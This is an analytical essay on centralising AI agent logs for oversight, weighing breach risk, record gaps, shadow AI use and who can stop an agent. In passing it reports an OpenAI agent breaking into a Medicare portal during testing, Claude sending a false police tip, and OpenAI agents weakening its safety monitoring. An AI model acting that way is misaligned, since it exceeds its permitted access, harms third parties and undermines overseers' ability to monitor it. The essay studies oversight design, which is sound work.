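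Findings from different examiners may also be impossible to compare, like alarm counts from banks that log alarms differently. One examiner might count a medication error only if it reaches a patient, while another also counts errors that a pharmacist catches. If secrecy rules prevent the examiners from discussing their cases, they may never discover the difference. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but would presumably have to keep what it learns at one company from the other.

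EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The examiners could agree in advance to run the same 500 invented orders at every hospital, score them by the same rules and publish only the totals. The results would be comparable without anyone sharing a patient's record, but the tests would have caught the comma fault only if someone had thought to put a comma in one of the orders.

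## What a gathered record can and cannot establish

If the nine operators could lawfully send every log to one store, an overseer could read all of them without visiting the operators. The argument for a central store would still require that the logs capture the events that matter (premise 1) and that together they are enough to support a finding about the agent (premise 3). Either premise can be false even if every operator obeys every rule.

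### AI use that no log covers

Suppose an engineer at the grid operator is checking a repair schedule the agent proposed. She photographs the screen with her own phone, asks a public chatbot which jobs can wait, and postpones an inspection because the chatbot suggests it. The agent's log includes the proposal and her change but not the chatbot's advice, so a reader would assume that the decision was her own.

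Unapproved AI use of this general kind seems to be common. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. Only one organisation reported no unapproved use, which it attributed to blocking the tools early. An interviewee at another organisation guessed that 80 or 90% of people used them. Staff mostly used the tools to draft documents, look things up and write code. Nobody reported unapproved agents, and the known leaks of information had caused no serious harm.

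Security software catches some of this. One organisation's monitoring raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month, and another could see staff uploading large numbers of documents to ChatGPT. But several interviewees expected a ban to push people onto personal devices, where the organisation would see nothing. Only one organisation had a clean record, and that record is hard to interpret because its staff may have stopped using the tools or switched to their phones.

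Approved software can also leave a gap in the record. Interviewees complained that suppliers switched on AI features in products the organisation had already assessed, or changed the underlying model without notice. An operator might log every use of a document editor without knowing that AI wrote half the document.

The interviews are good evidence that unlogged AI use is widespread in these three sectors, but weak evidence of how much there is. Managers can report only what they have noticed or suspect, and frontline staff may use AI more than managers know. For the nine operators, unlogged use means that a complete log of the agent can still omit other AI that influenced the same decisions.

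### A federal order to gather security logs

Even ordinary computer events, such as logins and network connections, are hard to gather in full. The US government tried after hackers breached SolarWinds, whose network software many agencies used. In August 2021 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, issued memorandum M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021). The memorandum required agencies to forward certain logs to central systems automatically and almost in real time.

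The memorandum ranked logs by importance. Agencies had one year to earn a "basic" rating by collecting the most critical logs, and two years to earn an "advanced" rating by collecting all required logs and making them accessible to the agency's top security centre. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could request logs from any agency. The memorandum therefore centralised records within each agency rather than in one national store. It exempted national security systems.

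Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checked 23 civilian agencies at the two-year deadline. GAO reported in *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023) that three agencies were at the advanced level, three were at basic, and 17 had not reached basic.

The scoring makes this look worse than it was, because an agency reached a level only if all its systems did. One that had met 98% of the basic requirements still counted among the 17. Still, 17 agencies cited a lack of money or other resources as an obstacle, 17 needed more storage, 12 had trouble with old or complicated technology, and eight were short of staff. One agency was collecting 7 terabytes of logs a day and would have needed to collect 70. Another expected to need more than nine years unless it got money for contractors.

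OMB withdrew the order on 22 May 2026 and replaced it with M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026). Vought credits the old order with improving agencies' basic capabilities, but writes that some requirements, such as keeping vast amounts of data with no clear use, proved "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". Agencies may now leave logs in separate places if their top security centre can readily reach them.

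The new deadlines run from the day CISA published its technical guidance, which was 20 August according to *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026). Agencies must reach the lowest level by 18 December 2026 and the advanced level by 6 July 2027. When GAO last updated its list, all 19 of its logging recommendations were still open. GAO now plans to judge agencies against the new memorandum.

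The new targets also allow some records to be missing. At the advanced level, an agency's inventory must include 90% of a system's devices and software, and logs must cover 90% of what is in the inventory. An agency could therefore meet both targets with logs covering only 81% of the total (0.9 × 0.9). An AI tool that staff installed without approval is especially likely to be in the unlogged 19%, because nobody registered it.

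M-21-31 is a discouraging precedent for a central store of AI logs, because most agencies could not meet its deadline even though they all belonged to one government. They failed mainly for lack of money, storage and staff, so their failure is little evidence of how useful the logs would have been. Officials at two of the three successful agencies credited work that began before the order, which was consolidating security centres at one and streamlining security services at the other. Centralising may therefore be easier for organisations that have already done some of it.

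### A complete record that leaves the question open

Suppose the hospital's log is complete and nobody has altered it. A patient has died after receiving a drug the agent ordered, and the hospital says a human reviewed the decision. The log has three relevant entries: the agent proposed the order at 14:02:10, user 117 approved it at 14:02:14, and the order went to the pharmacy at 14:02:15.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a test of whether a record can settle a yes-or-no question about a specific event. The test does not cover broader judgements, such as whether a system is fair. A record passes only if some procedure, applied to the record alone, would always give the right answer. It therefore fails if two different histories would leave identical records but the answer is yes in one and no in the other.

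The three entries fail this test. In one possible history, user 117 is a pharmacist who had already studied the patient's chart, and the software would have held the order until she decided. In another, user 117 is a trainee who cannot reject orders, and the software sends every order after five seconds whatever the trainee does. Both histories produce the same three entries, so proving that nobody has tampered with the entries would not show which history occurred.

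Janssen argues that the record also needs typing, which ties an entry to a legal category. Here, the log would have to identify user 117 as an authorised reviewer. In Janssen's view, the record must also include the relation between events that makes the finding true or false. For human intervention, the reviewer must have had the authority to stop the order at that moment and enough time to use it.

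The hospital could therefore record the reviewer's role and powers, when the order first appeared on her screen, and whether the software was waiting for her. If the log left out her role and powers, it would show that somebody had time to object, but not that the person was qualified. The other two details matter because a record that a pharmacist clicked a button would not show that the click made any difference.

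Even the fuller record shows only that a human was able to intervene. The claim "A human reviewed this decision" also implies that the person thought about it, which no log field can show directly. Janssen presents the test as necessary but not sufficient, because a record can have all the right fields and still be incomplete, mislabelled or deliberately misleading.

A large collection of logs can provide indirect evidence. If pharmacists at all three hospitals approve nearly every order within five seconds, an overseer has good reason to suspect that the reviews are a formality. That evidence concerns the hospitals' general practice and would not show what happened to the patient who died.

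Logs that share an identifier can still fail to show whether information passed from one agent to another. In another of Janssen's examples, one agent reads confidential files about a business deal and a second agent sends messages to a trading desk. Both are allowed to do this. The organisation has a problem only if information from the files reached the desk, and a log of actions does not show where the contents of a message came from. A record that traces the source of each message will still miss cases in which a person reads one screen and types into another.

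An investigator can look beyond the log to the staff rota, which would show who user 117 was, and to the software's settings, which would show whether orders wait for approval. Janssen's test limits what a record can establish by itself, but an assurance case can draw on other evidence. That limit matters more to a central overseer than to the hospital, because the rota and the settings stay at the hospital.

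The test may be trivial if records in use already have the necessary fields. Janssen plans to give the same cases to three panels of experts but has not yet reported any results. The first panel would see a plain log, the second would also see how pieces of information derive from one another, and the third would see the log with both these links and the legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third, the test would be wrong or pointless in that setting. The EU AI Act's logging duty does not explicitly require the links or the categories, so an operator could comply with it and still have no record that human oversight was possible.

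### Knowledge that stays with the operator

Some entries mislead anyone who doesn't work with the system. Suppose the grid operator's agent postpones an urgent repair to a damaged power line by six weeks. An overseer in another country would probably consider this a serious error. But the operator's engineers know that the line has carried no power since a factory closed, though the equipment register still lists it as active.

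The opposite mistake is more dangerous. The agent sends a crew to a routine job on Tuesday, and the overseer sees nothing unusual, but the engineers know that this crew has not trained for work on live lines. In both entries, the relevant fact is missing because the operator never wrote it down, not because someone removed it, as hospitals might do with records they send abroad.

American agencies have had a similar problem with a system that automatically shares signs of cyberattacks. A joint government report from 2021, cited by GAO, found that much of the information lacked necessary context. An internet address labelled "suspicious" is of little use to an agency that doesn't know what the attacker did there. Some of the information was also redundant, because the system did not remove identical entries from different contributors. Officials at nine agencies told GAO that they received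 so much threat information, from so many sources, that some could be out of date before analysts finished with it.

The Defense Information Systems Agency responded by having people review the entries and add context by hand. The grid operator could do the same for its logs. It could also send records of changes to permissions, safeguards and approval procedures, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends preserving. But this takes staff time, and engineers are unlikely to write down that a line is dead if everyone around them already knows.

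### Two incidents that took almost three months to report

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Australian government systems, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the model reached both public and non-public files. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives a timeline drawn from OpenAI's account and press reports. OpenAI discovered the break-in in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and testing because of a separate incident involving Hugging Face.

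On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Staff read the email the next day and told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defence, on 15 September. They first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

The government therefore had no notice for 84 days. OpenAI had not noticed the break-in for about the first 58 days, and for the other 26 or so it knew but was still investigating. OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The prime minister said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra too.

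On 18 July, a month after the Medicare break-in, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police also had a record of the tip, but their system had marked it as spam. Anthropic told them about it 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Those two dates do not show how long Anthropic had known. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

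In each case, a single company was running its own model and presumably had records of what the model did. No border or secrecy rule kept its staff from reading them. The delays occurred because the companies weren't looking at the records, and in OpenAI's case also because it waited to report. Keeping records was still useful, because OpenAI could hardly have found the June break-in two months later without records of its earlier tests.

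Reading records promptly takes a lot of people. The nine operators' agents set off about 900 alarms in a normal week. If an analyst needs 20 minutes for each, a central team would need 300 hours a week, or eight full-time analysts. If the operators checked their own alarms, each would need about 33 hours, or roughly one analyst, so the central team would save only about one analyst overall. If its analysts had to call the operator about every alarm and this doubled the time, the team would need 16 people.

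The team could raise the alarm threshold, but it would then miss more real faults. Some faults set off no alarm in any case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites research which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in the generative AI cloud services studied.

### Which gaps a central store makes worse

A supporter of central aggregation can fairly reply that local records have all these gaps too. The engineer's conversation with the chatbot is missing from the grid operator's own log, the hospital cannot tell from its three entries whether anyone reviewed the order, and OpenAI overlooked a break-in by its own model. The gaps are a reason not to rely on logs alone, wherever operators keep them, but most don't justify keeping the logs apart.

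The loss of context is the exception, because it results largely from moving the records. Context can also be lost when engineers forget why a line is dead or leave the company, but until then an overseer has to ask them.

Centralising logs does not make an ambiguous entry more ambiguous, and it may help, since a central body could refuse files that leave out the reviewer's role and powers.

Unlogged AI use is missing from the record wherever the record is stored, but storing logs centrally might increase such use. If staff at the Australian organisations would respond to a ban by using AI on their phones, some might do the same if they knew a regulator would read their prompts. This is only a guess, since the interviewees were talking about bans, and people may mind monitoring much less than a ban.

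A central office would have less reason than OpenAI to delay reporting a fault in OpenAI's model, but operators may check their own logs less carefully if they believe somebody else is checking them. The office would also have to report its findings faster than Services Australia, which took four days after reading OpenAI's email to tell the country's cyber defence agency.

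## The central store as a target and a single point of failure

A central office that could read every log would have to look after nine organisations' prompts, documents and decisions. Premise 4 of the argument for a central store is that gathering all this does not add more risk than it removes. Opponents reply that the store would attract attackers, that one outage would cut the overseer off from all nine operators' logs at once, and that a single overseer would repeat its mistakes across all nine. Some also fear that the body holding the records would gain power over the people described in them.

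### One large breach or several small ones

Suppose a store of logs has a 2% chance of a breach in any year, and an intruder copies everything in it. If all nine operators' logs are in one store, there is a 2% chance each year that all of them are copied and a 98% chance that none are.

If each operator has its own store and the breaches are independent, the chance that at least one of the nine operators loses its logs in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. The chance that all nine lose them in the same year is 0.02⁹, or about one in two quadrillion. Over ten years, the chance of at least one breach is about 18% for the single store and 84% for the nine separate stores.

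On average, both arrangements expose 0.18 operators a year (9 × 0.02). The single store has a 2% annual chance of exposing all nine operators, while each of the nine separate stores has a 2% annual chance of exposing one. Splitting the store makes a breach about eight times as likely, but each breach usually exposes only one operator.

Records can reveal more together than apart, as the defence ministry's supply requests did, so equal losses can cause unequal harm. A fraudster would pay more for a hospital's note of a patient's gambling addiction if a bank's log showed that the patient had just borrowed €20,000. Nine operators form 36 pairs, and any pair might have records that combine in this way. If harm grows with the square of the number of operators exposed, a breach of all nine does 81 times the harm of a breach of one, and the single store's expected harm is nearly eight times that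 of the nine stores.

Harm can also grow more slowly than volume. If the public would lose faith in the agent after any breach, however small, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one breach, which is about eight times lower with the single store.

The table includes two variations, which the cases below help to assess. Harm is in units of one operator's breach.

| Arrangement | Chance of some loss | Chance of losing all nine | Expected operators exposed | Expected harm if it grows with the square |
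|---|---|---|---|---|
| One store, 2% risk | 2% | 2% | 0.18 | 1.62 |
| Nine independent stores, 2% risk each | 17% | Almost nil | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Nine stores, half of each one's risk from shared software | 10% | 1% | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| One better-defended store, 0.5% risk | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.045 | 0.41 |

All four rows assume that each operator's logs are in only one place. In practice, a central store would usually hold copies, because operators need their own logs to run the agent and many will have to keep them under the EU AI Act. The central store would then be a tenth place to break into. If it were no safer than the others, the expected number of operators exposed would double to about 0.36. Even if the store's risk were only 0.5%, the expected number would rise to about 0.22. Better security can make this increase small, but adding copies cannot reduce exposure, so the store has to be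 justified by the harm it helps to prevent.

### Is the centre better defended?

A specialist body could probably afford better security than a small hospital. If it cut the yearly risk to 0.5%, the expected loss would fall to a quarter. But if harm grows with the square of the store's size, the centre would need to cut the risk to about 0.26% to match the expected loss from nine ordinary stores. Attackers would also try harder to breach a store that covers a hospital, three banks, a power grid and a defence ministry. A gang might spend a year on it, even if it would not spend a month on the hospital alone.

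Even technically skilled AI developers can fail at basic security. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security firm Wiz examined the public-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. It contained over a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys to DeepSeek's software services. Visitors could run queries from a web browser and had full control over the database's operations. An intruder could therefore presumably have altered the logs as well as read them. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

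The keys show one way harm can grow faster than the volume of data, since a stolen key may open systems that are only mentioned in the log. Otherwise, we can learn fairly little about central oversight from the case, because DeepSeek kept these logs for its own use and a hospital could leave its own database open just as easily. Wiz deliberately limited its search to what it needed, and did not report that anyone else had taken the data.

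The FBI's National Crime Information Center is a closer match for a national log store. Police across the United States use it to track wanted people, missing persons and stolen property. The Associated Press's *FBI Investigating Apparent Hack of Its Key National Criminal Justice Database* (2026) first reported a possible intrusion in November. President Trump soon acknowledged the hack, but its scope was still unclear (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump acknowledges FBI crime database hack as scope remains unclear*). The case suggests that a specialist government agency may not be able to keep attackers out, but it is weak evidence about how much a central store can lose until investigators establish what the intruders reached.

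### Salt Typhoon and stores that fail together

Nine stores limit the damage only if a breach of one does not make a breach of the others much more likely. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese state, gives reason to doubt this. In a two-year campaign, it got into at least nine American telecom companies and the systems they use to answer legal requests for wiretaps, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025).

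CISA and the FBI said in a joint statement that the intruders had stolen customers' call records and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests. The intruders also compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics.

A wiretap system lets an authorised outsider see inside a company. An AI operator would build something similar if it kept its logs on its own systems but let an inspector search them. The Salt Typhoon breaches are therefore at least as much a warning about giving overseers access as about central storage. The telecom companies kept their records in separate places, and one group still reached many of them.

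However, the hackers may not have come for the wiretap systems. A senior FBI official said these were just one of several targets and that the campaign had "much broader" aims, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). A later advisory from CISA (2025) and its partners described overlapping activity against critical infrastructure across sectors and continents. Spreading operators across four countries and several industries may not make their breaches independent either.

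In the third row of the table, each store still has a 2% yearly risk, but half of it comes from a flaw in software that all nine use, which would expose all of them at once. The chance of total loss rises from almost nothing to 1%, half that of the single store. The nine operators already use the same agent, and they would probably use the developer's logging software too. They could reduce the shared risk by buying different logging products, but would then have to work harder to keep their logs in a common format.

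### Seventeen days of incomplete logs at Microsoft

A store can also fail without an attacker. Late on 2 September 2024, a bug interfered with some of the programs that upload logs from Microsoft's cloud services to its internal logging platform. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* explains that Microsoft triggered the bug while releasing a fix for another. Engineers noticed on 5 September but took two more weeks to introduce a partial workaround, restarting the programs periodically. Customers permanently lost some sign-in records and security alerts.

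The cloud services kept running. Microsoft said the bug affected only the collection of log events, according to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*. A Microsoft vice-president told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had fixed the problem by undoing a change to one service, so a single change had damaged the records of several products.

If the same thing happened to the nine operators, their agents would keep placing orders and reviewing loans while the overseer's records were missing entries. A partial loss could be worse than a complete one, because somebody would probably notice if nothing arrived. In the earlier example, a faulty update raised the weekly total of alarms from 900 to 990. If the upload software dropped a tenth of the entries that week, the overseer would count 891 alarms and think the week was normal.

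Numbered entries would reveal the gaps, and operators could keep their own copies to resend. Centralisation is also only part of the problem in this case, because nine separate stores running the same faulty upload software would have lost entries too.

An outage of this length would not remove the benefit of pooling either. If the faulty update arrived on the first day of a complete 17-day gap, the overseer would still detect it in about three and a half weeks, including one week of data after the gap. A single operator would need nine weeks to see it as clearly.

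The monitored systems can also cause gaps. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its own agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

### One overseer's mistake at nine sites

A central team would decide once which events to review, then apply that decision everywhere. Suppose the team saves time by skipping any medication order a human has approved. If pharmacists at all three hospitals approve orders without reading them, the team will miss the agent's errors at all three.

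Suppose any overseer has a 20% chance of missing a fault that affects all nine operators. A single overseer would miss it at all nine 20% of the time. Nine independent overseers, one for each operator, would each miss it 20% of the time. Either way, the fault would go unnoticed at 1.8 operators on average. But if the nine overseers can warn one another, the fault goes unnoticed only when all of them miss it, and the chance of that is about one in two million. Dividing the work therefore has an advantage here that it lacked in the breach calculation, provided that secrecy rules let the overseers share warnings.

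Central auditors are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes, since they may have had the same training or may use the same AI model to read the logs. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls central auditors "single points of failure" and cites research on the biases of AI judges, which may favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, or answers from their own model family.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 58-year-old man who has an irregular heartbeat. Two AI models calculate a score that determines whether he needs a blood thinner. Both correctly give him two points, one for high blood pressure and one for diabetes. But one model confuses his age with other numbers in his notes and skips the rule that adds a point for ages 65 to 74.

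An overseer who checks only final scores would approve both models. A 70-year-old man whose only other risk factor is diabetes should also score two, but a model that skipped the age rule would give him one. If a central overseer approved that model for every hospital, there would be no second reviewer to catch the mistake.

This example is invented, and the objection rests more on such reasoning than on documented failures of central AI overseers. A single overseer can also be easier to correct. Once the central team learned that its rule about approved orders was bad, it could change the rule for all nine operators the same day, while nine separate teams might each have to discover the mistake.

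### Courts and creditors

The holder of the records may lose or misread them. Other people may also have legal claims to the records, and the holder's promises may not bind those people.

In 2025, news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted it to stop deleting ChatGPT conversations. The judge first refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise chats that users wanted deleted. In May, after OpenAI gave no commitment to preserve the chats, the judge ordered it to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

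OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The preservation order covered most ChatGPT subscriptions but not those for large businesses and universities, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It also excluded business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their prompts. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but a month later it was still holding some data from April to September because of the plaintiffs' demands. OpenAI had also argued that keeping logs longer would create new risks of a breach, The Decoder reported.

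In January 2026, the court upheld orders that OpenAI hand over 20 million chat logs. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes the safeguards that had satisfied the judge: the sample was a tiny fraction of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the plaintiffs could use the logs.

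The case is good evidence that a court can override a deletion policy, and that people can use logs for purposes their authors never considered. It is not evidence of abuse, because the court limited both the amount of data and its use. A preservation order can even help an overseer, for example by stopping an operator from deleting the logs of a fatal error.

Courts can also give such orders to hospitals and banks that keep their own logs. But a litigant would then have to pursue nine holders in four countries, whereas a single order to a central store could freeze all nine operators' records.

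Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction its platform along with its users' chats. Forty-two attorneys general objected. The chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

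Users had discussed self-harm and suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists. In its privacy policy, Character.AI had told them, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that, according to the states, the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data. The only bidder known at the time had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it.

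The sale also included the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it had flagged. These scores matter most for AI oversight because an overseer would produce similar assessments, which can be more damaging than the chats they are based on. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction, subject to court approval, and that the transfer would exclude minors' accounts and data.

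A public agency is very unlikely to go bankrupt and sell its files, so the case is mainly an argument against giving a central log to a private company. But records under public control can still change hands. A legislature can move them to another agency, and a regulator can change a log's owner, as the SEC has proposed for the Consolidated Audit Trail.

### Concentration of power

Researchers anticipated this problem before AI agents were in wide use, when agents still struggled with some simple tasks. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) examined identifiers that mark an agent's actions, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to find out where, why and how people use agents. They wanted more research on these measures, including their dangers, before anyone rushed to adopt them.

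The central worry is that if agents do much of what people now do for themselves, a record of an agent's activity will also show what the person it acts for is doing. Such a record might be easier to collect than one of human activity, because everything the agent does passes through the company that runs it. That company, or a government with power over it, could use the records for surveillance.

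People can avoid the company by running an agent on rented computers. Chan and colleagues considered asking cloud providers to monitor these agents, but a few providers dominate the market, so this would come close to monitoring much of society. Banks and websites could instead refuse agents that did not come from certified companies. Users might then have to accept a certified company even if it logged too much about them or its agents worked badly in their language.

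Chan and colleagues suggested matching the amount of data collected to the activity's risk. Monitoring does not always require storage, since software can check an action as it happens and then discard the data. An overseer who does need records could start with totals, then move to records without names, and get a named person's file only with an independent adjudicator's approval. Chan and colleagues also raised the idea of data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide who may use the data.

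Later work has mostly put more weight on the need for records. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that without visibility, policymakers cannot be confident that agents operate safely, and that developers and regulators should make visibility a priority. It adds that AI agents, unlike human ones, can be designed to record their own activities in detail. This is a good argument for keeping logs, but it doesn't require one body to hold them all.

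*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* supports distributing monitoring more widely because no single organisation can see every sign of harm. Huang and colleagues object more directly to central power. They complain that AI providers control access to their models, set the safety standards and settle disputes about them, and they propose a network of auditors with no central owner.

The holder of a log can gain power over organisations as well as individuals. In 2023, Chinese hackers got into email accounts at American companies and government agencies. Critics blamed Microsoft for giving only customers who paid extra access to some of the logs that might have exposed the intrusion. Microsoft later made those logs available to all government agencies that used its audit service. If the agent's developer held the nine operators' logs, a hospital that suspected the agent of a fatal error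 might likewise depend on that developer for the evidence.

The objection is much weaker against a body that receives only weekly alarm counts, which reveal little about any patient or borrower. It is strongest against one that holds every prompt and can also decide who may use the agent. By contrast, Chan and colleagues point out that people harmed by agents may know exactly what an agent did and still have no power to stop it.

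## Central and local authority to permit and stop

Premise 5 of the argument for a central store is that the centre can act in time. Whether it can depends on its powers as well as on what it can see.

Authority over an AI agent consists of four powers, and one body need not hold them all. The first is setting rules, such as a limit on the payments an agent may release without human approval. The others are permitting a particular payment, stopping that payment or the agent altogether, and judging afterwards whether the release was right and whether the agent should stay in use. A regulator can spend months on a rule or a judgement, but an agent may need permission within a second, and stopping a payment helps only before the money has gone.

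Suppose a faulty update makes the payment processor's agent release 12 fraudulent transfers an hour, averaging €8,000 each. If somebody at the processor stops it after ten minutes, it will have released two transfers, worth €16,000. If a central office takes three hours to notice, telephone the processor and agree on what to do, the agent will have released 36, worth €288,000. Premise 5 therefore fails for this fault. It is more plausible for the small rise in alarms described earlier, which a central count would reveal weeks sooner.

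### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, he distinguishes two properties of risky systems. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that its designers did not foresee. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads quickly because the steps follow a fixed order and there is little slack. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

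At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Operators could easily have handled any one of them, and three had happened before. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Over half the core melted, and the rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

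Perrow argues that tightly coupled systems need central command, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. He also argues that complex systems need local discretion, because only people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. A system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs both arrangements, and he thinks combining them is "difficult, and perhaps impossible". He finds that risky systems tend to err towards centralisation because designers and managers prefer it, though he grants that an immediate central response has advantages. He sees no clear solution short of massive and inefficient redesign.

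The nine operators face some of the same difficulty. When a held payment led to a substitute drug and a patient's bad reaction, nobody at the processor or the hospital could have foreseen the whole chain of events. The developer's updates also couple the operators tightly, since one mistake can reach all nine within minutes. The developer could loosen that coupling fairly easily by sending each update to one operator a week before the rest. A week would be long enough to reveal an obvious fault, but probably not a small rise in alarms.

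### The reply from aircraft carriers

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, questioned the view that organisations doing hazardous, tightly coupled work must eventually fail badly. They studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers. Given the steep hierarchy on board, they expected constant formal orders and were surprised by how flexibly the crews worked.

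The standard example is an aircraft carrier, where even the lowest-ranked sailor may abort a landing, although the ship keeps its full chain of command. Researchers in this tradition argue that an organisation can be both centralised and decentralised if it trains people so thoroughly that they respond alike without waiting for orders. By the same reasoning, a pharmacist and a loan officer who had practised responding to the same faults could each stop the AI agent without calling the developer.

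Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think the carrier research shows much less. The sailor may abort a landing but never order one, and the conditions for aborting are fairly simple. Carriers are also loosely coupled, because the crew can delay or divert a plane. The original researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when the navy could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. Flight operations are also only part of a carrier's work, and *Organizing for Reliability* cautions that the units studied in the original research may not represent the organisations around them.

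Local decisions can be dangerous in tightly coupled systems. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the ferry accident at the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable each made decisions that could seem reasonable to them, but they did not know how their decisions affected one another.

A narrower lesson from aircraft carriers still holds despite these objections. Many people can have the power to stop something if stopping is safe, even if very few have the power to start it. Aborting a landing is usually safe because the plane can fly round and try again.

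### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work if a legitimate leader orders its use, and must never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Many precautions that help meet one requirement make the other harder to meet.

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that neither a rogue officer nor an ally's soldiers could use one without a code from higher command. But if an attack destroyed the headquarters or cut the link, the code could not arrive and a locked weapon would be useless. President Eisenhower had earlier accepted the opposite risk by authorising some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies if they could not reach him. British prime ministers write sealed letters to the commanders of missile submarines, who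 open them only if an attack has destroyed the government at home.

The launch system for America's Minuteman missiles makes launching harder than stopping a launch. Normally two launch centres have to send the command. If only one sends it, a timer starts, and another centre can cancel the launch before the time runs out.

Even so, the political scientist Scott Sagan found many accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces. Training was ineffective, and organisations often failed to learn from accidents because their own interests got in the way. According to Perrow, who is not a neutral judge, Sagan tested both theories against these cases and found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Sagan also argued that extra safety devices can do more harm than good, so adding another lock or approver does not necessarily improve safety.

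A payment agent faces a much milder version of the dilemma many times a day. Refusing a genuine transfer breaks the "always" half, and releasing a fraudulent one breaks the "never" half. Unlike nuclear planners, the payment processor can count both kinds of error and adjust its rules. But inaction does harm sooner with payments, because a hospital that cannot order medicines is in trouble the same day, while a missile can sit unused for decades without harming anyone.

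### Who can set the rules

Writing rules is the easiest of the four powers to centralise, because it doesn't have to be done in a hurry. But a central body can bind only the organisations that accept its authority or are legally subject to it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share, and different people can act in each tier when something goes wrong.

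| Tier | Source of common rules | Who can act | Basis of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation that governs every agent | That organisation, across the whole system | It knows where every agent came from |
| Federated governance | An agreement among organisations, or a mediating party | Each organisation over its own agents, and the shared framework | The framework vouches for participants |
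| Open environments | No central authority, only voluntary standards | Each organisation over its own agents, and collective action | Verification, or no trust at all |

A hospital that runs several ordering agents is in the singular tier and can stop them all. Once those agents deal with the processor's agents under agreed rules, the arrangement is federated, and the hospital can no longer stop every agent involved. An organisation can also leave the singular tier without noticing. If a drug supplier starts using an agent to answer the hospital's messages, the hospital depends on an agent it does not govern, even though it has changed nothing itself.

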